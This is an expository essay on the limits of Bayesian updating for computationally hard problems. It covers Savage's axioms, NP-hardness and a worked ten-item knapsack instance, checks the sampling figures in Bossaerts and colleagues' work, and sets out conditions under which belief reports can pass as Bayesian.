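# Limits of Bayesian updating for computationally hard decision problems

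## Bayes' rule, expected utility and hard problems

Bayesian decision theory is a mathematical account of how an agent, such as a person, firm or machine, should form beliefs and make choices under uncertainty. The agent assigns a probability to each way the world might be, revises those probabilities as observations come in, and picks the action with the best average result. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science credits the modern form of the theory to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, who worked independently in the early twentieth century and treated probability as a measure of how strongly someone believes something.

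The theory suits an agent that lacks information. It is less clear how it helps an agent that has all the information it needs but has not yet worked out what follows from it. For example, a hiker may know the value and weight of every object on the floor and still not know which ones to pack. The hiker faces computational uncertainty, which means not knowing an answer that follows from information one already has, because one has not done enough computation.

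### Revising a belief

Bayes' rule fixes how far an observation should move a belief. For a hypothesis H and a piece of evidence E,

P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E).

P(H), the prior, is the probability of the hypothesis before the agent sees the evidence. P(E | H), the likelihood, is the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true, and P(H | E), the posterior, is the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence. Bayesian updating applies the rule to every possible state of the world. The agent multiplies the prior probability of each state by the likelihood of the observation in that state, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

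The encyclopedia's example is a blood test for a disease that afflicts 2.5% of the population. The test is wrong 5% of the time for both sick and healthy people. John tests positive. For "sick" the product is 0.025 × 0.95 = 0.02375, and for "healthy" it is 0.975 × 0.05 = 0.04875. The two add up to 0.0725, so the probability that John is sick is 0.02375 / 0.0725, or about 33%. He is still probably healthy, because there are so many more healthy people than sick people that false positives outnumber true ones. A second positive test, if its errors are independent of the first test's, would raise the probability that he is sick to about 90%. Each test gives John information about his blood that he could not have got by thinking harder.

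To choose an action, John also needs utilities, which are numbers that measure how much he wants each outcome. The expected utility of an action is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose that treatment always works but lowers John's utility by 10 units, while untreated disease lowers it by 40. Before the test, waiting lowers his expected utility by 0.025 × 40 = 1, so he should wait. After one positive result, waiting lowers it by about 13, so he should take the treatment.

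A traditional argument for obeying these rules is that an agent who breaks them will accept a series of bets that each look fair but together lose money whatever happens. Some theorists doubt that exposure to a sure loss proves irrationality.

### The Savage framework

John used probabilities and utilities to make a choice. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the American statistician Leonard Savage started with choices instead. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had already shown how to derive utilities from preferences when the probabilities are given. Savage's axioms yield the probabilities as well, as *On rereading Savage* (2021) explains.

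The framework has three ingredients. A state is a full description of how the unknown facts turn out, and exactly one state is true. A consequence is what the agent ends up with. An act assigns a consequence to every state: "take the treatment" leads to one consequence if John is sick and another if he is healthy. The agent has preferences among acts, and Savage put seven axioms on those preferences. Bossaerts, Yadav and Murawski (2018), in *Uncertainty and computational complexity*, treat the last three as technical. The four that matter here are these:

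- The first axiom demands completeness and transitivity. Given any two acts, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent, and if it prefers g to f and h to g, it prefers h to f.
- The second axiom, usually called the sure-thing principle, covers two acts that have the same consequences outside some event. The agent's choice between them may depend only on what they do inside that event.
- The third axiom keeps tastes the same across states. An agent that prefers $10 to $5 prefers it in every event that it thinks possible.
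- The fourth axiom lets an observer read beliefs off bets. An agent that would rather have a prize ride on rain than on snow must keep that preference when the prize changes from $10 to a car.

Savage illustrated a sure thing with a businessman who would buy a property if the Democrats won the next election and would also buy it if the Republicans won, and so should buy it without waiting for the result. Baccelli and Hartmann (2023), in *The Sure-Thing Principle*, point out that Savage used the phrase "sure-thing principle" for this informal idea, which motivates both his second and third axioms.

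From the axioms Savage proved a representation theorem. For any agent that satisfies them there is exactly one probability measure μ over states, together with a utility function U over consequences, such that

the agent prefers g to f exactly when E_μ[U(f)] < E_μ[U(g)],

where E_μ is the average under μ. The function U is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit, much like a temperature scale. An agent that obeys the axioms therefore chooses as if it were maximizing expected utility under one set of probabilities. Whether it calculates anything of the kind is a separate matter. The derived probabilities and utilities need not be the agent's actual beliefs and desires, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* observe.

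The theorem guarantees coherence, but Bossaerts and colleagues stress that coherence is not fast learning. Someone convinced that the laboratory tosses a fair coin to decide each test result assigns a positive result a likelihood of 0.5 whether John is sick or healthy. Her probability therefore stays at 2.5% after one positive test and after a hundred, without violating any axiom. Bayesian updating learns as quickly as any method can when likelihoods are accurate and random samples are repeated, but the axioms don't guarantee these conditions.

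Completeness requires an agent to compare every pair of bundles, which is more demanding than it looks. Ten goods form 2^10 = 1,024 possible bundles, which make 523,776 pairs. (Bossaerts and colleagues give 102,247,563 comparisons, but that is the number of ways to rank ten things with ties allowed.) Large counts like these are weak evidence on their own that completeness is unrealistic, because ten numbers are enough to rank every bundle if the values of the goods simply add up. A better reason for doubt is that even an agent with such simple preferences may be unable to find its highest-ranked bundle within a budget.

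### Problems that are hard to compute

Finding the best bundle within a limit is the 0–1 knapsack problem. There are n items. Item i has a value v_i and a weight w_i, and the knapsack holds at most W. The task is to choose x_i = 1 (pack it) or x_i = 0 (leave it) for each item so as to

maximize Σ v_i x_i, subject to Σ w_i x_i ≤ W.

An instance is one particular input to a problem, here one list of items with one weight limit. Here is a small one, with a limit of 10 kg:

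| Item | Value | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 6 kg |
| B | 7 | 5 kg |
| C | 6 | 5 kg |

There are eight possible sets, counting the empty one. Any set that contains A and another item weighs at least 11 kg, which is too heavy. Of the remaining sets, the best is B with C, worth 13, while A alone is worth 9. A has both the highest value and the highest value per kilogram, so packing the most attractive item first misses the best set even in this small example.

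Checking every set works for three or ten items. But with 100 items there are about 1.3 × 10^30 sets, and a machine that tested a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years to check them all.

Computational complexity theory studies how the number of steps needed to solve a problem grows with the length of the input. A method runs in polynomial time if, on inputs of length n, it never takes more than k × n^c steps, for some fixed numbers k and c. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that have such a method, and theorists call these problems tractable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* acknowledges that the label is rough, since a problem would qualify even if its fastest method took n^1000 steps, which nobody could run. A method that takes n^3 steps, by contrast, needs only a million for an input of length 100.

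A second class, NP, contains the yes-or-no problems for which a suitable piece of evidence lets someone confirm a "yes" in polynomial time. Mole (2025), in *Computational Complexity*, uses a jigsaw puzzle to show the difference between finding an answer and checking one. Assembling a large puzzle may take a painstaking search, but anyone can see at a glance whether the finished puzzle is right. In the yes-or-no version of the knapsack problem, the question is whether there is a set worth at least 13 that weighs no more than 10 kg. Someone who receives the set {B, C} can confirm the "yes" with two additions.

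Those two additions show that B and C are worth 13, but not that no other set is worth more. Nobody knows of a kind of short proof that would show this for every knapsack, and complexity theorists widely believe that none exists. So an agent that tries sets one at a time learns what each is worth without learning whether it has found the best one.

A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for solving it would yield one for every problem in NP. Finding the best knapsack is NP-hard. No one has found a polynomial-time method for any NP-hard problem or proved that none exists, so whether P equals NP remains an open question.

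NP-hardness is a claim about how the work grows with input length in the worst case, meaning for the most laborious input of each length. It does not apply to a single instance, since a computer could store that answer in advance. Mole's example is Tetris, where the proofs of hardness use sequences of blocks that theorists built to be difficult, so we can infer little from them about the sequences that players actually meet. The size of the numbers also matters. Dynamic programming, a standard technique, solves a knapsack with whole-number weights in a number of steps roughly proportional to the number of items times the weight limit. This is quick when the limit is 265 but impractical when the limit has fifty digits, because each extra digit adds only one symbol to the input but multiplies the work by ten.

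### Two ways of not knowing

Someone who has not worked out 7,919 × 6,841 might give a 50% probability that its thousands digit is odd, and the same probability that a coin not yet tossed will land heads. Thinking will not reveal how the coin lands, so they have to watch it. They can settle the question about the digit without observing the world, since a minute with a pencil gives 54,173,879, whose thousands digit is 3, an odd number.

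Standard probability theory allows the first 50% but not the second. One of its axioms gives probability 1 to any hypothesis that is true in every possible outcome. The product is 54,173,879 in every state that an agent could consistently describe, whether or not it rains and whether John is sick or healthy. "The thousands digit is odd" is therefore true in every state and must get probability 1. "The thousands digit is even" excludes it, and the probabilities of exclusive hypotheses add, so "even" must get 0. The same argument applies to any other arithmetical statement, because no such statement is true in some states and false in others.

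An agent that meets this standard has logical omniscience, which means it knows every logical consequence of what it knows. The usual axioms of arithmetic leave some statements undecided, but they settle every product, best knapsack and digit of pi. Bayes' rule never changes the agent's probabilities on these questions, because they are already 0 or 1 and stay there whatever the likelihood. By the same standard, the reader who said "50%" was irrational, since anyone who pays 50 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the digit is even loses 50 cents in every possible state. That seems harsh on someone who had not yet done the multiplication, and only an opponent who had done it could exploit the mistake on purpose. Philosophers have proposed ways to relax the requirement of logical omniscience, and a bet on a distant digit of pi is a good test of them.

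The axiom also makes no distinction between the result of a short multiplication and the factors of a 400-digit number, which no existing computer may be able to find. Complexity theory does distinguish them, and Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, includes logical omniscience among the philosophical problems it helps to clarify. Savage himself claimed less for his theory than many of his successors did. According to *Making decisions in large worlds*, he meant it for "small worlds", in which it is always feasible to look before you leap, and he called the idea that every world is small "ridiculous" and "preposterous". A knapsack problem with 100 items is hard to fit into that scheme, because nothing about it is hidden, yet looking at every set of items would take 40 trillion years.

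Three questions apply to any agent that faces a problem of this sort. The first is whether its behaviour can be described as Bayesian. The representation theorem makes this a question about choices, so an agent that has never heard of Bayes might still fit the description. The second is whether the agent could compute what that description requires. Bossaerts and colleagues reject the defence that an as-if model, which claims only to match behaviour, requires no computing. They argue that an agent whose choices always match the solution of an intractable problem must somehow have solved it. The third is whether more data would help. It would help John, but another thousand observations of the weather or of coin tosses would leave the reader who has not worked out the product exactly as uncertain about the digit as before.

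## Ten securities and ten knapsack items

Bossaerts and colleagues test Bayesian updating on two problems that look almost the same. In both, an agent gathers evidence about ten securities, each of which pays $1 or nothing, and then keeps three. In the first problem, chance determines which securities pay, and the agent gets noisy signals about each one. In the second, the best solution to a knapsack problem determines which pay, and the agent can see every item's value and weight from the start. They conclude that Bayesian updating is a fast way to learn from the signals but an ineffective way to learn about the knapsack.

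The conclusion about the signals is easy to confirm, but the one about the knapsack is less secure. The agent also searches at random and revises its beliefs by a rule of its own, and either could be the reason it is slow.

### Learning from noisy signals

Each security starts with a 50% chance of paying. In every round it gives a good or bad signal. A security that will pay gives a good signal with probability 0.7, and one that will not pay gives a good signal with probability 0.3.

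The arithmetic is simplest with odds, meaning the probability that the security pays divided by the probability that it does not. The odds start at 1 to 1. A good signal multiplies them by 0.7/0.3 = 7/3, and a bad signal multiplies them by 3/7. One bad signal therefore cancels one good one, and only the surplus matters. After g good signals in 30 rounds the odds are

(7/3)^(g − (30 − g)) = (7/3)^(2g − 30).

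Over 30 rounds, a security that will pay gives 21 good signals and 9 bad ones on average. This surplus of 12 good signals puts the odds that it will pay at (7/3)^12, or about 26,000 to 1, so the agent ends up almost certain. Seven good signals in the first ten rounds already give odds of about 30 to 1, or a probability of 97%. A security that will pay has only about a 0.6% chance of giving more bad signals than good ones over all 30 rounds. In the run that Bossaerts and colleagues simulated, only securities 8, 9 and 10 paid, and the agent's beliefs about them soon separated from its beliefs about the other seven.

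The agent needs only ten running counts to update its beliefs, one for each security, because the signals are independent of one another. Ten securities can pay in 2^10 = 1,024 combinations, and 30 rounds of ten signals have 2^300 possible histories. Bossaerts and colleagues say that the completeness axiom would require preferences over all of these, but they agree that updating is tractable here.

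### Securities that pay on a knapsack

Now suppose that each security belongs to an item, and pays $1 if that item is in the optimal knapsack. The weight limit is 265, and these are the items:

| Item | Value | Weight | Value per unit of weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 21 | 1.476 |
| 2 | 141 | 97 | 1.454 |
| 3 | 46 | 32 | 1.438 |
| 4 | 30 | 21 | 1.429 |
| 5 | 74 | 52 | 1.423 |
| 6 | 105 | 75 | 1.400 |
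| 7 | 119 | 86 | 1.384 |
| 8 | 160 | 116 | 1.379 |
| 9 | 59 | 43 | 1.372 |
| 10 | 71 | 54 | 1.315 |

The instance is older than the 2018 paper. In *Executing Complex Cognitive Tasks*, Meloso, Bossaerts and Copic (2006) gave it and seven others to students at the California Institute of Technology, and already attached a security to each item. Meloso, Copic and Bossaerts explain in *Promoting Intellectual Discovery* that they did not issue a security for each possible solution because there would be too many markets for anyone to trade in. Ten items have 1,024 subsets but need only ten securities if each item has its own.

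The agent of Bossaerts and colleagues learns by trying out knapsacks. It starts with a belief of 0.5 in every item. In each trial it picks items at random until it reaches the weight limit, adds up their value, and compares the total with the best it has found so far. It then gives each item a signal, which is 1 if the item belongs to the better of the two sets and 0 if it does not. In trial t the new belief in an item is

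(t − 1)/t × (old belief) + 1/t × (signal).

This formula is a running average. The belief in an item is the share of trials so far that ended with the item in the best known set. The initial belief of 0.5 has no effect because its weight in the first trial is (1 − 1)/1 = 0.

Suppose the agent first draws items 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, worth 322. Its beliefs in those five items go to 1 and its beliefs in the rest go to 0. Next it draws items 1, 3, 4, 6 and 8, which are worth 372 and become the new best set. Then it draws items 2, 5 and 8, which are worth 375 and are the optimum. Items 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 8 have each been in the best set after two of the three trials, so the agent's belief in each of them is 2/3. Although the agent has found the optimum, it has the same belief in the three securities that pay (2, 5 and 8) as in three that don't (1, 3 and 4).

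In the simulation by Bossaerts and colleagues, 30 trials were not enough to show which items belonged in the knapsack. Beliefs were still swinging between high and low in the later trials.

### Solving the instance

An agent that looks at the numbers can do much better than this. A common shortcut, the greedy method, packs items in order of value per unit of weight, which is the order used in the table. Items 1 to 5 are worth 322 and weigh 223, which leaves 42 units of weight. The lightest remaining item, item 9, weighs 43, so the method stops at 322. This is a poor result. Of the instance's 82 filled knapsacks, meaning sets within the weight limit to which no further item can be added, only three are worth less.

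Greedy still gives an upper bound on the optimum. If the agent could cut an item and pack part of it, the best it could do would be to fill the last 42 units with 42/75 of item 6, which adds 58.8 and brings the total to 380.8. Packing only whole items can't beat this, because being allowed to cut items only adds options. All the values are whole numbers, so the optimum is at most 380.

*Computational complexity drives sustained deliberation* uses the name "greedy" for a different shortcut, which picks the largest available item that still fits. Here it picks item 8, then item 2, which leaves 52 units of capacity. Items 7 and 6 are too heavy, but item 5 weighs exactly 52. Items 2, 5 and 8 together weigh 265 and are worth 375.

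This is the optimum, but so far the agent knows only that the best value lies between 375 and 380. Packing the most valuable item first failed on the three-item knapsack with a 10 kg limit, and Meloso and colleagues stress that nobody can tell in advance which shortcut will solve a given instance.

Branch-and-bound, a standard method for problems like this one, splits the possible sets into groups, calculates an upper bound for each group by allowing an item to be cut, and discards any group whose bound is no better than the best set found so far. For the sets without item 2, the bound is about 374.6, reached by packing items 1, 3, 4, 5 and 6 and 64/86 of item 7. This is less than 375, the value of the best set found, so one calculation eliminates 512 of the 1,024 sets. For the sets that contain both item 2 and item 10, the bound is about 375.9. Since values are whole numbers, none of these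 sets can be worth more than 375, which eliminates another 256. Further splits deal with the remaining 256 in the same way, and the agent then knows that no set beats items 2, 5 and 8.

Bossaerts and colleagues would call this deduction and contrast it with statistical inference. The agent has tried only one or two knapsacks, but it has learned about hundreds of others because the items' values and weights limit what those knapsacks could be worth.

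### Nearly the right value, mostly the wrong items

The second-best knapsack contains items 1, 3, 4, 6 and 8. It also weighs exactly 265 and is worth 372, 99% of the optimum. But it has only item 8 in common with the optimum, so four of the five matching securities would be worthless.

A more valuable knapsack can lead the agent to choose worse securities. Suppose the agent picks three securities at random from the items in a knapsack it trusts. It earns $0.60 on average from the set worth 372, because one in five of those items pays. It earns $1.20 on average from the greedy set, which is worth only 322 but contains items 2 and 5, which both pay. Picking three at random from all ten securities earns $0.90 on average.

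Meloso and colleagues wanted their experiment to have this property, so they never based payment on the value of participants' proposed knapsacks. Coming close to the optimal value would earn nothing by itself.

A small change in the limit can also change which sets are best. If the limit falls from 265 to 264, the two best sets no longer fit. Two others then tie for the highest value, 370: items 1, 5, 6 and 8, and items 1, 3, 5, 8 and 9. Neither contains item 2, which both of the earlier sets contained.

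Rough measurements of an ordinary quantity give roughly the right value, and averaging more of them usually improves the estimate. The abstract of a talk in Caltech's *Behavioral Social Neuroscience Seminar* gives the distance between Sydney and Melbourne as an example of an unknown that an agent in classical decision theory treats as random and learns about by sampling. Each good signal about a security is likewise a small piece of evidence about that security, whatever the other nine do. But whether item 2 belongs in the knapsack depends on the exact weights of all the other items. Bossaerts and colleagues argue that an agent therefore cannot expect to learn which items belong by averaging over the sets it happens to try, and this part of their argument is sound.

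### How many draws it takes

Bossaerts and colleagues correctly count 82 filled knapsacks. They take the chance of drawing the best one in any trial to be 1/82. They then say the agent has only about a 5% chance of finding it within 30 trials and needs about 400 trials for a 95% chance.

These figures do not follow from 1/82. The chance of missing the optimum 30 times in a row is (81/82)^30, or about 69%, so the chance of finding it is about 31%. Reaching a 95% chance takes 245 draws. The two printed figures are also inconsistent with each other. If 400 draws gave a 95% chance, 30 draws would give about 20%, not 5%.

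The agent may not draw every filled knapsack equally often. Their description would also fit an agent that goes through the items in random order and packs each one that fits. To find the optimum, this agent must reach items 2 and 8 before any of the seven wrong items. It must also reach item 5 before items 1, 3, 4 and 9, any of which would take up the space that item 5 needs. The chance of such an order is exactly 1/100, so the agent has a 26% chance of finding the optimum within 30 draws and needs 299 draws for a 95% chance.

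| How the agent draws | Chance per draw | Chance within 30 draws | Draws for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| As printed by Bossaerts and colleagues | 1/82 | about 5% | about 400 |
| Each filled knapsack equally likely | 1/82 | 31% | 245 |
| Items in random order, skipping misfits | 1/100 | 26% | 299 |

The comparison they draw from their figures still holds after the correction. Listing all 82 filled knapsacks takes 82 evaluations, not counting the bookkeeping needed to produce the list. This is still quicker than 245 or 299 random draws, and it leaves the agent certain of having found the optimum, whereas an agent sampling at random doesn't know when it has drawn it. People may not know either, since *How Humans Solve Complex Problems* (Murawski and Bossaerts, 2016) reports that participants who found the solution appeared not to realise it.

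Random sampling takes only about three times as many evaluations as listing, and this ratio doesn't grow with the problem. If there are N filled knapsacks and each is equally likely to be drawn, a 95% chance of drawing the best one takes about 3N draws, because the chance of missing it every time, (1 − 1/N)^(3N), is close to 5% for any large N. Listing takes N evaluations, so the ratio is about the same for 82 knapsacks as for 82 trillion, though neither method is practical for 82 trillion. An agent that only lists misses the large savings that come from using the values and weights, as branch-and-bound does.

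More sophisticated randomised algorithms haven't removed the difficulty either. Monte Carlo algorithms finish on time but may return a wrong answer, while Las Vegas algorithms always return the right answer but take an unpredictable time. Bossaerts and colleagues note that nobody knows whether any randomised method can find optimal solutions to an NP-hard problem in polynomial time.

### Random search and Bayes' rule

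These are all objections to drawing knapsacks at random. They apply to Bayes' rule only if a Bayesian would have to learn this way, and there are good reasons to doubt that.

To begin with, the averaging rule does not come from a likelihood. It never asks how probable an observation would be if a given set were optimal. Bossaerts and colleagues acknowledge that the rule leaves out the true likelihoods, but they consider this harmless because Savage lets an agent start from any prior, including a mistaken one. That freedom covers only the starting point. Once an agent has assigned probabilities to states and to what it will observe in each state, Bayes' rule fixes every later belief, and they do not derive their averages from any such assignment. (Whether some unusual prior could produce the same numbers anyway is a separate question, which belongs with the study of belief reports.)

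The averaging also causes some of the delay. Suppose the agent first draws the optimum in trial 20, and the optimum contains item 8 but not item 1. Suppose also that the best set after every earlier trial contained item 1 but not item 8. By trial 30, the agent's belief in item 8 is 11/30, or 0.37, and its belief in item 1 is 19/30, or 0.63. It still prefers the worthless security on item 1, ten trials after drawing the optimum. An agent that bet on its best set so far would have preferred the security on item 8 since trial 20.

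Bayesian theory also does not require the agent to draw at random or to try the same set twice. An agent that draws at random but never repeats a set needs 78 draws for a 95% chance, instead of 245, and never more than 82. Bossaerts, Bowman and colleagues (2018) use the same two examples in *Asset Pricing under Computational Complexity* and concede in a footnote that sampling need not be random. The abstract of *Resource allocation, computational complexity, and market design* claims only that random sampling is ineffective for the knapsack problem and that people rarely use it.

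The footnote also contains the reply that an agent can apply Bayes' rule only if it knows the probability law that generates the values of knapsacks given the optimum. It can't know that law unless it has already solved the problem, "but then learning is pointless". Bossaerts and colleagues similarly defend the averaging rule by saying that it would be unreasonable to expect the agent to know the true likelihoods.

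The reply is correct about true likelihoods, but a Bayesian can use likelihoods that reflect its own ignorance. For example, an agent might know that there are 82 filled knapsacks and consider every ranking of them by value equally likely. It tries them one at a time, without repeating any, and updates only on how they rank. After k trials, the probability that it has tried the best knapsack is k/82, and if it has, that knapsack is the best seen so far. The agent's probability that its current best is optimal is therefore 30/82, or 37%, after 30 trials, and 100% after 82. These are proper conditional probabilities that the agent can compute without knowing the solution, but it learns exactly as fast as someone who works through a list.

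This agent learns slowly because its prior ignores all the information in the table of items. A prior that favoured items with a high value per unit of weight would change the agent's bets along the way, for better or worse. Bayes' rule determines how confident the agent should be after each trial, but does not by itself determine which sets the agent tries. The number of trials needed depends on that choice, so the example shows that the rule did not cause the 245 draws, the 299 or the 400.

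### Whether the agent has anything to learn

The agent that treats all rankings as equally likely is not strictly Bayesian, because a strict Bayesian must be logically omniscient. The values, weights and limit imply that items 2, 5 and 8 are optimal, just as two factors imply their product. A logically omniscient agent would therefore assign probability 1 to the securities for those items and 0 to the other seven before trying any knapsack, so it would pick the right three and collect $3.

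A standard Bayesian does not learn at all in this example, so the example cannot show such an agent learning slowly. It can still show that the standard theory assumes away the agent's whole difficulty. This objection is more basic than the one about slow sampling, and it doesn't depend on the averaging rule or the number of draws.

In the asset-pricing paper, Bossaerts and colleagues anticipate the objection that nothing about the knapsack is really uncertain, since all the information is public. They appeal to de Finetti, who they say held that uncertainty arises when logical inference alone cannot answer a yes-or-no question. Taken literally, that definition counts against them, because logical inference alone does settle which items belong in the knapsack. It supports them only if "cannot" means that the agent lacks the time or ability to carry out the inference. That reading is reasonable,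 but it drops the assumption of logical omniscience, and a theory that drops it has to say which probabilities the agent may hold.

Meloso and colleagues had argued in 2006 that no such repair would work for hard knapsacks. In their model, the agent starts with a positive belief in each of the 2^n possible sets, then revises each belief when it receives a signal, for instance that one set is worth more than another. They assume that revising the belief in a set takes at least as much work as adding up the set's value. An agent able to revise all its beliefs could therefore have computed all the values instead, kept track of the highest, and found the optimum. So the agent can update its beliefs only if it can also solve the problem, in which case it has no uncertainty.

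The proof is valid, but its assumption about work is weak, because an agent doesn't always have to revise its beliefs one by one. With the signalled securities, ten counts represented 1,024 combinations of payoffs. The agent that considers all rankings equally likely needs to store only its best set and a record of the sets it has tried, because its beliefs in all the untried sets stay equal. Comparing two knapsacks changes thousands or millions of these beliefs at once, with no extra work. However, pricing the securities from these beliefs requires counting the untried sets that contain each item, which may be hard in a large problem. The proposition therefore applies to agents that must work out each belief separately, and does not show that every form of updating is as hard as solving the problem.

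### What remains of the claim of intractability

Bossaerts and colleagues also argue that it is unreasonable to assume that people always choose the option that maximizes expected utility, because many economic decisions contain a knapsack problem or something similar, and finding the best knapsack is NP-hard. How well the ten-item instance supports this argument depends on what kind of answer the agent needs.

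The instance itself is easy for a computer, and not only because it is short. Dynamic programming fills in a table with one row for each item and one column for each weight from 1 to 265. The entry in row i and column w is the best value that the first i items can reach within weight w. Write it as f(i, w), with v_i and w_i for the value and weight of item i. Then

f(i, w) = the larger of f(i − 1, w) and v_i + f(i − 1, w − w_i).

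The first option leaves item i out. The second packs it, if it fits, and makes the best use of the remaining weight. Each entry needs one addition and one comparison, because the previous row already holds both of the older values. For the last entry, the best value without item 10 is 375. Packing item 10 leaves 211 units of weight, in which the other nine items can reach 295, for a total of 71 + 295 = 366. The larger number is 375, and tracing the choices backwards gives items 2, 5 and 8.

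The table has 10 × 265 = 2,650 entries, more than the 1,024 subsets, so for ten items the method saves nothing over checking every subset. The method helps with longer lists. For a hundred items with similar weights and a limit of 2,650, the table has 265,000 entries. A computer can fill them in well under a second, but it could never check all the subsets.

The size of the table depends on how precisely the weights are written. *Sequential Decision Problems with Weak Feedback* (2022) multiplies fractional values and weights by 10,000 and rounds them to whole numbers, which makes the table 10,000 times as large. Here, that would turn 2,650 entries into 26.5 million. Even one row of 265 numbers is too much for a person to hold in the head, which is partly why *Computational complexity drives sustained deliberation* leaves dynamic programming out of its candidate models of behaviour. That is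 evidence about human memory rather than about intractability in the technical sense.

The claim is weaker still if approximate solutions are allowed. Some economists say that people come close to maximizing expected utility without doing so exactly. Bossaerts and colleagues answer, correctly, that for many computational problems a guaranteed close approximation is as hard to compute as the exact solution. But a guaranteed close approximation to the value of a knapsack is easier to compute than the exact value.

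Greedy alone gives no guarantee. If one item weighs 1 and is worth 2, another weighs 100 and is worth 100, and the limit is 100, greedy packs the small item and gets 2 out of a possible 100. A scheme that Meloso and colleagues describe, due to the computer scientist Sartaj Sahni, repairs this. It tries every starting set of up to k items, fills the rest of each knapsack greedily, and keeps the best result. With k = 1 on the ten-item instance, it starts from item 7, adds items 1 to 4, and reaches 367, or 98% of the optimum. In general the scheme guarantees at least k/(k + 1) of the best value. According to *Computational complexity drives sustained deliberation*, the work grows as n^(k + 1), which is polynomial for any fixed k. (On this instance the scheme reaches 375 only at k = 3, by trying the optimal set itself, although Meloso and colleagues list the instance at level 2.)

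Rounding gives higher accuracy with less computation. The agent rounds the items' values down to a coarser unit and uses dynamic programming to find the lightest set of items for each rounded total. If the unit is small enough, the rounding errors add up to at most 1% of the best value. For 100 items this takes about 100 million table entries, however many digits the original values and weights have. The agent can therefore get within 1% of the optimum in seconds, even when no known method is guaranteed to find the exact optimum in a reasonable time.

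Whether this helps the agent depends on its goal. If it cares about the value of what it packs, as a hiker does, it can get as close to maximum utility as it likes with a moderate amount of computation. If it holds securities on the items, a set with close to the optimal value may be worth nothing to it. The set worth 367 shares only item 2 with the optimum, so by this measure it is no better than the set worth 372.

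An agent that approximates can also break the axioms while losing very little value. In the asset-pricing paper, Bossaerts and colleagues give an example with two knapsacks, each with a weight limit of 2. One offers items with values and weights (2, 1), (3.5, 2) and (1, 1), and the other offers only the last two of these. The greedy algorithm reaches 3 with the longer list, because it starts with the item worth 2 and then has no room for the one worth 3.5. With the shorter list it reaches 3.5. An agent that judged the lists by these results would prefer the shorter one, even though the longer one includes all its items. Bossaerts and colleagues call this a violation of the sure-thing principle. It looks more like a failure to recognise a dominated option, since the example contains no uncertain event, but the choice is incoherent either way. A more accurate approximation reduces the value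 lost to such mistakes but doesn't rule them out, because it can still rank two lists wrongly when their true values are close.

Savage's theorem requires an agent to obey the axioms exactly. An agent that always ranked such lists correctly would have to know the exact value of the best knapsack in each, so for long lists of numbers with many digits it would need to solve an NP-hard problem. The claim of intractability therefore holds for exact obedience, but it does not show that an agent must do badly if it maximizes a knapsack's value only approximately.

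A remark by Bossaerts and colleagues about the signalled securities better supports the wider claim. Updating was easy there because the signals were independent, so ten counts could replace a table of 1,024 probabilities. When many uncertain facts depend on one another, computing their probabilities is NP-hard in general, and so is approximating them. Rounding doesn't help with this as it does with knapsack values. An agent may therefore face an intractable computation even when its uncertainty is ordinary uncertainty about facts it has not yet observed.

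## Belief reports that could pass as Bayesian

The knapsack agent of Bossaerts and colleagues averages its signals instead of multiplying by likelihoods, but an analyst who sees only its reported beliefs might not be able to tell it apart from a Bayesian. An agent's reports are rationalizable as Bayesian if there is a prior and a signal process (the probability of each signal in each state) under which a Bayesian would report the same beliefs.

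Whether belief reports could pass as Bayesian depends mostly on what the analyst knows about the signals. An analyst who knows nothing about them has to accept nearly every agent as possibly Bayesian, including agents with obvious biases. The knapsack agent still fails this test, but it would pass with a small change to its rule.

### Current beliefs and possible next beliefs

Suppose an agent gives a hypothesis H probability p and is about to see one of two signals. Its belief will then be either q₁ or q₂, where q₁ is higher. A Bayesian could give these reports if and only if p lies strictly between q₂ and q₁.

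To see that every Bayesian meets this condition, let a be the probability that the agent gives to the signal that leads to q₁. H can be true together with either signal, so

p = a × q₁ + (1 − a) × q₂.

The agent considers both signals possible, so a is strictly between 0 and 1, and p is strictly between q₂ and q₁.

For the other direction, suppose p does lie strictly between them. The analyst can solve the equation for a:

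a = (p − q₂) / (q₁ − q₂).

The analyst then supposes that this first signal has likelihood a × q₁ / p if H is true and a × (1 − q₁) / (1 − p) if H is false, and that the other signal has the remaining probability in each case. With these likelihoods, Bayes' rule updates p to q₁ after the first signal and to q₂ after the other, so a Bayesian could have made the reports.

For example, if a belief of 0.5 moves to either 0.9 or 0.4, then a = 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2. The signal that leads to 0.9 has likelihood 0.2 × 0.9 / 0.5 = 0.36 if H is true and 0.2 × 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.04 if H is false. The other signal has likelihoods 0.64 and 0.96, which give a posterior of 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.96) = 0.4, as required.

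An agent whose belief in H moves from 0.5 to either 0.6 or 0.7 after a signal cannot pass as Bayesian, because no average of 0.6 and 0.7 is as low as 0.5. Trading on these beliefs can also guarantee the agent a loss. Before the signal, it will accept 50 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if H is true. After either signal, it will pay at least 60 cents to buy the ticket back, so it loses at least 10 cents whether or not H is true.

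Shmaya and Yariv (2016) study the general case in *Experiments on Decisions under Uncertainty*. The current belief must be a weighted average of the possible next beliefs, with a positive weight on every one of them. Equivalently, it must lie in the relative interior of their convex hull. The proof is much the same as for two signals. The analyst treats the weights as the probabilities of the signals, and multiplies each weight by the matching posterior to get the joint probability of that signal and each state. If the reports continue over several rounds, the condition must hold after every sequence of signals that the agent might have seen.

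Passing as Bayesian is harder when an agent reports several beliefs. Suppose an agent gives items 1 and 2 a probability of 0.5 each. The first of two possible signals raises both beliefs to 0.9, and the second lowers item 1 to 0.4 and item 2 to 0.1. The reports on either item alone could come from a Bayesian. But the beliefs about item 1 average to 0.5 only if the first signal has probability 0.2, and those about item 2 only if it has probability 0.5, so no Bayesian could report both.

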